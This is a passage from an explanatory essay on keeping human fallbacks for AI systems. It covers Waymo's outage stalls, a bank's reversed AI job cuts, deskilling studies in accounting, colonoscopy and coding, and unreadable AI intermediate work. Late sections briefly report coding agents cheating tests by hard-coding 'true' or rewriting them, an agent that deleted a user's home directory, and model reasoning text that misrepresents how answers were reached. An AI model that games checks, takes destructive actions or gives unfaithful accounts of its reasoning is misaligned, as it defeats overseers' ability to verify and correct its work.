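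Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its vehicles had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had ordinary causes such as congestion. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), mention more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.

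A team of this size can be ample on a normal day. Suppose an average of 30 cars need an answer at once, each for its own reasons. The number of independent events usually varies by about the square root of the average, here five or six, so a team that can handle 50 would almost never fall behind. In a power cut, hundreds of cars may need help at once for the same reason, and the normal average doesn't predict that demand. If Waymo had 70 assistants on duty that evening and all of them had dropped their other work, each would still have had about 12 cars in the outage area.

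The service with 200 exceptions a day has the same weakness even if nobody switches its AI system off, because a change in the law could turn 2,000 ordinary cases into exceptions overnight.

Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 pm, but that did not clear the streets. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency cautions that its records were not designed to measure the effects of driverless cars, which are hard to separate from those of the outage itself. The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes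 on five calls without getting an effective response.

The stalled cars needed a driver, or at least someone who could reach them quickly and move them. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 vehicles and that emergency workers had to move two. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which emergency workers had to move vehicles. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

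Tesla (2026), a competitor of Waymo, told the CPUC that its cars had completed all their rides that day. Those cars had human drivers using driver assistance, which suggests that a driver in every car is a good fallback in a power cut, though Waymo's business depends on not paying for one. The completed rides don't show that Tesla's software is better.

Waymo's main changes reduce the need for human help. It can now mark a region as without power, so cars there send fewer requests for help, and an alert warns staff when requests jump. The FAA took a similar approach to the 737 MAX when it made the cutout switches less necessary but did not change their wiring. Waymo's changes should help in the next power cut but may not in an earthquake that also brings down communications. A Waymo manager told city supervisors in March 2026 that the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents,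 but he could not say how many people it had added.

A bill in the California Legislature, SB 1246, proposed at least one remote worker for every three driverless taxis. A fleet of 3,000 would then need 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. Outsiders can't easily judge what number would be enough. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

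Rules described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) have since required companies to respond to calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, meet standards for remote staff, and report immobilised vehicles. In May 2026, CPUC asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August it approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the power cut. CPUC staff replied in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that the DMV was responsible for the cars' safety on public roads. The approval therefore isn't evidence that Waymo now has enough people for another emergency.

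### A bank that reversed its cuts

Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It reversed the decision in August and, according to Information Age, confirmed that it had been wrong to call the jobs unnecessary.

The bank had claimed that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. Staff told their union that calls were increasing. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes managers offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, for refusing to be open about call volumes.

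The bank itself eventually admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", as quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. Even the bank's figure for the bot, 2,000 calls a week, gives weak support for the cuts. Divided among 45 people, it comes to about 44 calls each, or nine per working day, which isn't a full-time job unless the calls were very long.

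The bank didn't have enough people to answer the phones when calls rose. Overtime and team leaders filled the gap for a while, but both were limited. Fortunately, the bank found its mistake within weeks, when it could still offer the affected staff their existing jobs. A year later it would probably have had to recruit and train new people.

The public might never have heard of the error if the union had not contested it. A company that quietly rehires has little reason to announce it, so published cases are a poor guide to how common reversals are.

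### Workflows that nobody needs again

Many manual workflows can be shut down without causing trouble. Telephone companies don't keep switchboard operators in reserve in case the automatic exchanges fail, and hardly anyone thinks they should. When nobody misses a workflow, its closure leads to no audit or headlines, so the cases above can't show how often closing one is a mistake. Keeping every old process running would also take money that a deployer could spend on making the AI system more reliable.

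This is a good reply, and managers can often tell in advance which workflows it applies to by estimating how long the work can wait before someone is seriously harmed, and how long it would take to restore some way of doing it. If the work can wait longer than the restoration takes, closing the workflow is fairly safe. For example, an office that issues fishing licences could stop for a month and hire temporary staff, but an ambulance stuck behind a driverless car can't wait for a tow truck.

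The restored method may be simpler software or a second provider, as long as no single fault or provider outage can disable both it and the AI system. Managers should also ask whether one cause could make every case fail at once, because a small team can handle scattered failures but not simultaneous ones. Years of operation that included a recession and a change in the law are better evidence of the system's reliability than six quiet months.

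Michigan's fraud work could wait, so the agency didn't need hundreds of adjudicators in reserve. It still needed a person to look at each case, because a wrong finding could cost someone their wages. A deployer may need people to check individual decisions, to take over the whole workload, or both. A team large enough to check decisions may be far too small to take over the workload.

What the hypothetical service needs depends on what its 4,000 daily cases are. If they are parking permits, 19,000 late ones are a nuisance, but the city could tell its wardens to be lenient for a few weeks, so a team of 20 is plenty. If they are applications for emergency housing, the managers need either more people or a reliable way to find the 200 most urgent applications each day without the AI system. If the managers don't yet know how long the cases can wait, they can close the manual workflow in stages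 and leave the steps that are hardest to reverse until last.

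## Staff who no longer do the task

A deployer can keep its staff and still lose the ability to work without its AI system, because people forget how to do tasks they no longer do. Researchers call this skill erosion or deskilling. Organisations seldom let outsiders study it. The most detailed description comes from a Finnish accounting firm whose managers withdrew a reliable program to simplify their software.

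### The step nobody knew about

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues found the case they describe in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) by accident. They were interviewing 13 employees about automation in general when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with work that a program used to do for them. The researchers went back several times, most recently in 2020, and also spoke to the program's maker and a professional association. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews with 16 people.

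The firm has nearly 1,000 employees, and the unit keeps accounts for other companies. The lost skill was accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, whose cost a company writes off over several years. Finnish companies may write off different amounts in their accounts and in their tax returns. If a company writes off €10,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts one year and €15,000 for tax, its accountant has to record the €5,000 difference and carry it forward. Otherwise the differences accumulate and become very hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn this mostly by doing it.

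In 2008 the firm bought a specialised program. The accountants entered each asset's price and the method for writing it off, and the program did everything else, including producing a report laid out exactly like the tax office's form. It applied tax rules that its maker built in and updated when the law changed, so it was rule-based software, not AI in the current sense.

In 2015 the managers moved all accounting to one general system, which had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants asked for some to be added but couldn't say exactly which, because they didn't know everything the old program had done. One function, which allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax returns, was dismissed as a "luxury feature".

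Nothing seemed wrong for months. Then clients and the tax agency asked about balance sheets that didn't match, and the firm found that nobody had been allocating the differences. It had to hire consultants from the maker of the program it had dropped to reconstruct the missing amounts in Excel. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

This was a system-level override, though the managers didn't think of it as one. The firm still had its accountants, its records and the authority to do the work by hand. Some of the accountants had forgotten how to do certain steps, but they could have looked those up. The more serious problem was a step they didn't know existed, because they had no reason to look for it.

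Recovery was slow. The accountants could still open the old program offline for long-standing clients, so they could check their own calculations against its results and copy its forms into spreadsheets to work out its logic. They studied its manual and the tax rules, and asked colleagues in other departments. The firm held workshops on example cases, made outside courses compulsory, and had staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision, their skills were clearly improving. A deployer that rents an AI model over the internet may not have an old copy, and a model that doesn't follow fixed rules would be much harder to reconstruct in a spreadsheet.

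### How a reliable program weakened the accountants' work

As precautions, the firm let accountants press a key to see an explanation of the program's calculations, and it appointed one accountant as its expert user, who attended outside training and taught the others. Neither measure preserved the skill, which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute to a feedback loop.

Staff can make a burdensome task easier by practising for years until they are good at it, or immediately by giving it to software. The accountants relied on the program, saw no mistakes, and became complacent, assuming everything was fine without checking. Their complacency weakened three parts of the job.

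The accountants stopped following the steps of the calculation and rarely opened the explanations. They also stopped keeping their knowledge current, and one recalled losing interest during internal training because the program would apply the new rules anyway. They stopped checking reports before sending them to the tax office, and when the office had questions, at least one accountant pasted in the answers the program suggested.

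As staff lost these habits, they also lost the skill. The task became harder to do without the program, which gave them another reason to rely on it. A similar loop affected the managers. The program freed time for other work, the department's results improved, and nobody noticed any errors, so managers saw no reason to insist on training. Only the expert user had to attend the outside courses.

The program's accuracy drove both loops. If it had made a visible mistake every month, the accountants would have kept reading its reports. AI models make more mistakes than this program apparently did, which might keep staff more alert, but only if they notice the mistakes, and a fluent wrong answer is easy to miss.

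The evidence for the loop is limited. Only four interviewees had lost skills themselves. They described events from memory, and nobody had measured their skills before 2008. The researchers also showed the loop to four people at two other accounting companies, who recognised it from their own work. That makes the loop plausible, but testing it would require tracking accountants' skills over several years.

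### Polish doctors before and after AI

Studies of colonoscopy have counted results instead of relying on memory. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera passes.

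Budzyń and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI software in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

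The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, which is 39 more than they did, or about two per doctor.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the study's design can't establish that AI caused it. The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have had the same effect. The patients also changed somewhat, though the fall remained after the team adjusted for the differences it had recorded. One of those differences would be expected to raise detection, since the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often. But the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects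 what they find. Zhou adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients entered the unaided group at random.

The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that when the same centres did use AI, they found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%. That is a lower rate than the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although randomised trials usually find that AI raises detection. The difference is small enough that it could be chance. It could also mean that the doctors had become less careful even with AI, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas. If the later patients did have fewer, part of the fall in unaided detection was not caused by a loss of skill.

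Three months also seems a short time to forget a skill after 28 years. A change in attention is more plausible. Zhou mentions an earlier experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, as if they were waiting for it to mark something. Doctors could carry that habit over to days without AI, but they could probably lose it faster than they could relearn a forgotten skill.

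Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating in a reply in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, printed alongside a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found no other direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' unaided performance.

### Studies that found no decline

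*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who started with a high detection rate improved in both kinds of room, and those who started with a low rate showed no significant change without AI.

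As in the Polish setting, the doctors kept switching between working with and without AI, but over a much longer period. However, the three years of experience they gained may have hidden a loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the study covered a single centre, included no beginners, and had developers of the AI system on its team.

The detection rate may also be a poor measure of a doctor's skill. A letter about the same data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to tiny growths that matter less. A doctor's detection rate could therefore stay level while she gets worse at finding dangerous growths.

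Mori, the senior author of the Polish study, also co-wrote *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

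| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's odds of finding a polyp changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A fall as large as the 31% estimated in Poland therefore looks unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one remains possible. The figures for the less experienced group are weaker because three of its members did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

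Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may be real but temporary. If so, a hospital that switches its AI off for months faces little risk. The first days after an unplanned shutdown would be riskier, because the doctors would still have the habits they formed while working with AI.

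The largest recent study doesn't show whether doctors who use AI become less skilled at finding adenomas without it. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 American veterans' facilities that received AI devices with 97 that did not. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the devices were available and fell slightly elsewhere. But the researchers had no record of which examinations used AI, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, so they could not measure unaided performance. The abstract describes the effect on skill as undetermined. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy devices for all its facilities, which will leave fewer facilities without AI for comparison.

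### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and researchers can test them without it in simulators. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Most could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they seldom practised.

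The pilots had more trouble with the reasoning that automation normally does for them. Without a map display, some lost track of where they were. Others struggled to decide which navigation step came next or to recognise that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks. No one had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the study can't show how much any of them had declined.

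Hand-flying skills can also decline. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. The two studies are compatible, since a pilot may fly less precisely than before and still fly well enough.

Most AI systems in offices and hospitals take over reasoning, so the pilots' trouble with navigation is the more relevant result. The accountants had a similar problem, since they could still use a spreadsheet well but no longer knew what should be in it.

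### Working alone after AI help

Several recent experiments have tested how well people do on their own shortly after using an AI assistant. Most took minutes or days and involved people learning something new, so their results apply more to beginners than to experts who stop practising. However, researchers can randomly assign who gets help in these experiments, which rules out many of the doubts about the Polish study.

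Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked professional software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code). Those who could use AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and did not finish significantly faster, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The same paper describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved results at the time but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. With a typical spread of scores, the average person who received AI help would rank below about two-thirds of those who did not.

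Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite with 211 participants. Access to an assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations on a supervised test taken without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later.

The difference most likely comes from what people asked the AI to do. In the trials with 1,222 participants, AI use mainly harmed those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes found that participants who asked for explanations kept their gains, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost theirs once it was gone. Shen and Tamkin found a similar difference between engineers who engaged with the problem and those who delegated it. But in all three cases people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn anyway. To settle this, researchers would have to randomly assign how people use it.

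*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 programming students who had AI help with 26 who did not. Right after the session, 85% of the unaided students could accurately recall a line of the code they had just handed in, but only 48% of the aided students could. At a later test, 41% of the aided group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the unaided group. But the unaided students had worked nearly twice as long on one task, which may account for much of what they remembered. Recalling a line is also a fairly narrow test of whether someone can program.

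Outside the laboratory, the pattern varies between groups. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among users who were also on the rosters of elite contests. The paper suggests that contests which ban AI filter out people who use it as a substitute for practice, leaving those who use it to help them practise. The data are consistent with this explanation but can't prove it.

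In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. The AI may not have caused this gap, since weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help. But people's results while using AI also overstated how well they could do alone afterwards. A manager who judges staff by their output with the system running will therefore tend to overestimate how well they would cope without it.

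### Forgetting, never learning and losing the teachers

An organisation can lose a skill in three ways, and the Finnish firm experienced all of them.

Experts can forget how to do a task they once did by hand. One of the accountants, whom the researchers call Sue, had 15 years at the firm and had done fixed-asset work by hand before the program arrived. After losing the program, she felt unsure how to do the task. People like her can build on what they once knew, and may need only some old cases and a few weeks of practice. The evidence that AI in particular causes experts to forget is still weak. It rests largely on the Polish study, and the results from Japan and Norway point the other way.

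Novices may never learn the task. A colleague, Amy, had not done the work before the firm adopted the program, so she had no skill to refresh, and she saw little reason to acquire one while the program ran. She told the researchers that "you give up thinking about things for yourself". The experiments on unaided performance support this concern more directly than the concern about experts, at least when learners ask the AI for answers.

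AI can also help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies, although the retrospective study covered only six people. According to Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, an editorial on the American veterans' study warned that AI might instead become a crutch for trainees, hiding gaps in their skill until it is taken away. Both could be true of different trainees in the same hospital, and their results with AI switched on wouldn't show which of them had learned to see adenomas.

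Finally, the organisation loses the people who could teach others. The firm had concentrated its training on one expert user, which was cheap and worked for seven years. That person disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards. Much of the firm's remaining knowledge was lost as a result, because nobody else had been required to maintain it.

An organisation can lose everyone able to teach the work by hand through ordinary retirement. Suppose a department has twelve people who all learned the work by hand. Each year the two longest-serving members retire, and two newcomers learn the job with the AI system. After six years the department still has twelve people with the same job titles, and probably better performance figures, but none of them has ever done the work unaided. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants.

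The other losses are harder to repair once nobody is left who can teach the task. While a few practised people remain, they can refresh a colleague's memory or train a beginner. After they have gone, the organisation has to buy the knowledge from outside, as the Finnish firm did from the program's maker, and it may not be for sale. The maker knew the tax rules because they were the same for every client, but an AI provider is much less likely to know how a particular hospital or insurer used to handle its own awkward cases.

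### Skills that can go

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that some skills are not worth keeping, and give the example of drivers who no longer change gear by hand. Practising a skill that nobody needs takes time that staff could spend learning something more useful. Despite his frustration, the firm's accounting manager thought it should automate more because profit margins in his business were so thin.

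Van de Sande and colleagues apply this argument to colonoscopy. If software reliably spots polyps, doctors can focus less on spotting them and more on examining the whole surface of the bowel and deciding what to do about the growths they find. The researchers call this skill reallocation, and say it becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or misleading.

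This is reasonable, but a skill is obsolete only while the system that replaced it stays in use. The Finnish accountants had good grounds to think they would never again have to calculate these figures by hand. Then their managers removed the program, unaware of how much the staff depended on it. The head of the unit knew the work well herself and was surprised that her accountants couldn't say where the numbers in a tax report came from. The managers expected the accountants to have a skill that the accountants thought they could leave to the software.

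A deployer can avoid this misunderstanding by deciding openly which skills it is giving up. It can let a skill go if it has another way to get the work done and no longer expects anyone to vouch for the result. The accountants didn't meet the second condition because they were still legally responsible for reports they could no longer check. A deployer can also keep part of a skill. Staff who can no longer work quickly by hand can often still serve as a fallback if they know the steps and can recognize a wrong answer. If the pilot study is a guide, that knowledge fades sooner than the routine part of the job, so limited practice time should focus on it.

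The Finnish firm eventually compromised. It tried to automate some of the repetitive steps in its new system, and it expected each team to know the work well enough to solve most problems without the team leader. The accounting manager still regretted losing the program but called the change "a good return to the roots".

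## Intermediate work that people cannot read

Staff who still know how to do a task can correct an AI system midway only if they can see what it has done so far. The Finnish accountants relearned their work partly by tracing the old program's numbers back through its forms. An intermediate artifact is anything a system produces between its input and its final result, such as code, plans, logs, reasoning text or messages between AI agents. If nobody can read these, staff can accept the result, reject it or redo the whole task, but they can't correct an individual step.

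Suppose the insurer's AI system values a ruined floor at £900. If the file shows 12 square metres at £75 each, an adjuster who checks the floor plan may notice that the room measures 21 square metres. She corrects that figure, and the system pays £1,575. If the file shows only £900, she has to value the floor from scratch to find out whether the sum is wrong, and even then she won't know what caused the error. She needs to know the cause because a system that swaps two digits on one floor plan may be doing the same on hundreds of others.

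Early corrections also take less work. An AI agent might choose a database design in its first ten minutes and spend the next five hours building on it. Someone who reads the plan at that point can change one decision. If they see only the finished program, they have to throw away most of the work or accept the design.

### Four obstacles

An artifact can be unhelpful for four reasons: nobody kept it, there is too much of it, its form isn't meant for people, or it is readable but doesn't reflect what the system did.

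A coding agent may weigh three designs and choose one, but leave the deployer with only the resulting code. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich et al., 2026) reviews 76 blog posts, company articles and other sources, mostly by software practitioners. According to one source, when a senior engineer leaves a company, their notes and chat history remain, but when an AI session ends, the knowledge in it is "simply gone". A log that records when the agent changed a file, but not why, doesn't replace that knowledge. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) advises teams to record their reasons when they make a decision, because the reasons can be impossible to recover later.

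Instructions can also disappear while a system is running. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed another 80. One interviewee described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which ran out of room for their instructions, lost them and deleted the user's home directory. A correction from a person is also an instruction, so an agent could presumably lose it in the same way.

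Even a complete record may be too long to read. Another interviewee said that a week's code changes used to be a few hundred lines and are now 10,000 or 20,000, and that "people have started to give up". At three seconds a line, 20,000 lines take nearly 17 hours just to read. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the AI model Claude wrote 13 million lines of computer-checked proof in 11 days. At that reading speed, one person would need more than five years of full-time work to read them.

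Other artifacts are hard to read even when they are short. Many AI models write out reasoning text before they answer. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers but doesn't require the reasoning text to stay close to ordinary language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) tests how legible this text is by cutting it off before the answer and having other models predict where it is heading. This is a sensible test of whether the text still carries its meaning, but a model may be able to follow text that a person can't.

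Messages between agents can be hard to follow because there may be thousands of them, and each may depend on earlier ones that nobody saved. In the Fermat project, Anthropic found that even the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after the researchers moved it to a platform with a shared map of theorem statements, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. A mathematician who knows the proof language could also inspect such a map, although one with 29,500 intermediate theorems would take a long time to read.

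Finally, reasoning text can be clear and still misleading. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses school mathematics, where the steps can be checked, to show that a model can reach the right answer through invalid written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that developers who reward a model only for its final answers can't be sure that anyone can verify its reasoning text, or that the answers depend on that text.

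For someone trying to correct the system, that dependence matters most. If the insurer's system reached £900 another way and merely wrote "12 square metres at £75" alongside it, the adjuster's correcting the 12 to 21 may not change the payment. The text can still offer clues. In the same study, reasoning that scored well on both measures was more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations. Those features are encouraging, but they can't settle whether a particular text is accurate.

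A deployer that keeps every log will have too much to read. It can ask an AI model to summarise the logs, but then staff depend on the summary being accurate. Storey warns that AI-generated documentation can make a team seem to understand more than it does and make the gap harder to detect.

### Comprehension debt

The most detailed evidence comes from software, where the gap between what people understand of a system and what they would need to understand to change or repair it is called comprehension debt or cognitive debt. This differs from skill erosion, because a programmer who has lost no skill may still not know how a particular program works.

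Storey, who teaches at the University of Victoria in Canada, saw this in a course where student teams built software products. By week eight, one team could no longer make simple changes without breaking something elsewhere. The students blamed messy code. When she talked it through with them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

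Developers have always used code they did not fully understand, such as libraries or solutions copied from websites, but AI makes such code accumulate faster. Lyu and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that, by May 2026, its coding agent was writing over 80% of the code the company added to its own software. One of their interviewees had not written a line of code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Developers learn how code works by writing it, even if the code is poor. When they accept generated code instead, they have to make a separate effort to learn it, and deadlines discourage that effort.

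The gap is easy to miss while the software works. One practitioner quoted in a review by Tavantzis and colleagues describes a ten-minute fix turning into "a four-hour forensic investigation" because no one understands the system any more. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the review can't show how common the problem is because it selected sources that discuss it.

Some teams know that they are relying on code they don't understand. One interviewee told Lyu and colleagues that there was a "landmine" in the AI-generated code, but that the only choice was to keep moving. Knowing about the gap is better than not knowing, because the team can at least list which parts of the system nobody understands. However, the list won't help much during an outage if nobody has had time to study those parts.

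### How much people understand of code they generated

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the gap in 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program by hand and another with the help of an AI chat. For a third task, they read only the description. They did not know that they would be tested on their understanding afterward.

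The experimenter then inserted four errors into each program the participant had produced and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. The participant had to find them.

| Code | Inserted errors found | Average time spent | Estimated seconds per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 |
| Produced with AI chat | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 |

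People finished about 20% faster with their own code than with the code they had generated. They also found about 11% more errors, or about 3.5 of the four in each program instead of 3.2.

Oertel and colleagues tested statistical significance using a measure that combines the two results, the seconds a participant needed per error found. It was 22% lower for self-written code (p = 0.043, 95% confidence interval about 1% to 38%). The experiment supports the claim that people understand their own code better, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. The advantage of generated code over unseen code was much clearer, so people do seem to learn something from writing prompts and checking the answers.

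Using the AI still seems worthwhile for tasks this small. Participants took 14 and a half minutes to produce a program with it and almost 25 without, so they saved ten minutes and later lost thirty seconds. They also missed a few more errors and did not obviously use the saved time for extra testing. Ten participants admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one of them called it "a problem for my future self".

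Each task consisted of a single method, a unit of code short enough to read in one sitting. A larger system might produce a wider gap, because people would have to understand how its many methods interact. Participants used Qwen3-32B, a modest model, through a chat window, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Oertel and colleagues note that a better model could widen the gap by leaving people less to do, or narrow it by writing code closer to what they expect. Coding agents may well widen it. In an experiment by Balepur and colleagues, which the paper cites, students who built a website with an agent knew substantially less about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

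The test may also have measured memory as much as understanding. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in their own programs, compared with 34% in the generated ones. They took the test soon after programming, and an advantage based on memory would probably shrink over a few months. A developer repairing a two-year-old system might then gain little from having written it, unless writing it also gave them a more lasting understanding of how it works.

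### Handing the fault back to the AI

Developers who don't understand a faulty program can ask the AI to repair it. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study described this as routine, saying "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it". The AI analyses and fixes the fault, then the team runs regression tests to check that whatever worked before still works.

This is often sensible, since a good coding agent can find the cause of a fault faster than a person who has never read the code. But the team learns little from the repair, so it depends on the AI just as much for the next one. In the survey, 53.9% of respondents rated the practice effective, the lowest share for any of the twelve practices covered. The respondents all build coding agents, so they are unlikely to be biased against the idea.

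The practice is least useful when a deployer most needs an override. If the AI keeps failing to fix the fault, people have to take over a program they don't know. Six participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues described getting stuck in such a loop, pasting in one error message after another. A deployer that has switched off an AI it no longer trusts can hardly rely on the same AI to find out what went wrong. A model from another provider could help if the deployer can judge its answer.

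Another interviewee would give up on understanding the code and keep the specifications, tests and infrastructure needed to produce it again. When something needs to change, an AI would write a new version. Lyu and colleagues call this regenerative software and describe it as an emerging idea, although 67.1% of their respondents expected it to be effective. People would then need to be able to read the specification but not the program.

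### StrongDM's unread code

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team of three, founded in July 2025 at StrongDM, an American company that sells software for controlling who can access a company's systems. McCarthy is StrongDM's technology chief and belongs to the team. Team members are not allowed to write or review code. They write specifications and examples of use, and AI agents write, test and revise the program until it performs well enough.

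StrongDM's AI team found that ordinary tests were too easy for agents to cheat. An agent can pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returns "true", or it can rewrite a test that is stored with the code. The team therefore began to write what it calls scenarios, which describe how a user would work with the software from beginning to end, and often stored them outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective.

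An AI model judges the results. StrongDM runs the software through all the scenarios many times and estimates the fraction of runs that would satisfy the user. A plain pass or fail is too crude for software that contains AI, because it may behave differently each time.

StrongDM's product has to work with other companies' services, and testing against the real ones would be slow and sometimes dangerous. The agents built working imitations of six services, including Slack, Jira and Google Drive, and the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against them. As Willison understood it, the agents worked from each service's public documentation. A team member added that they checked whether the imitations behaved correctly by using the popular software libraries that customers use to connect to the real services.

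Willison visited in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations, but neither his account nor McCarthy's includes error rates or a comparison with software that people had reviewed. He was surprised that security software in particular was built this way. He also doubted that many firms could afford it, because McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 per engineer per day on AI use.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that similar AI models write the software and judge it, so both may overlook the same fault. StrongDM's method partly addresses this because people shape the scenarios, which the coding agents can't see, and other companies wrote the libraries that check the imitations. These safeguards reduce shared blind spots, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much.

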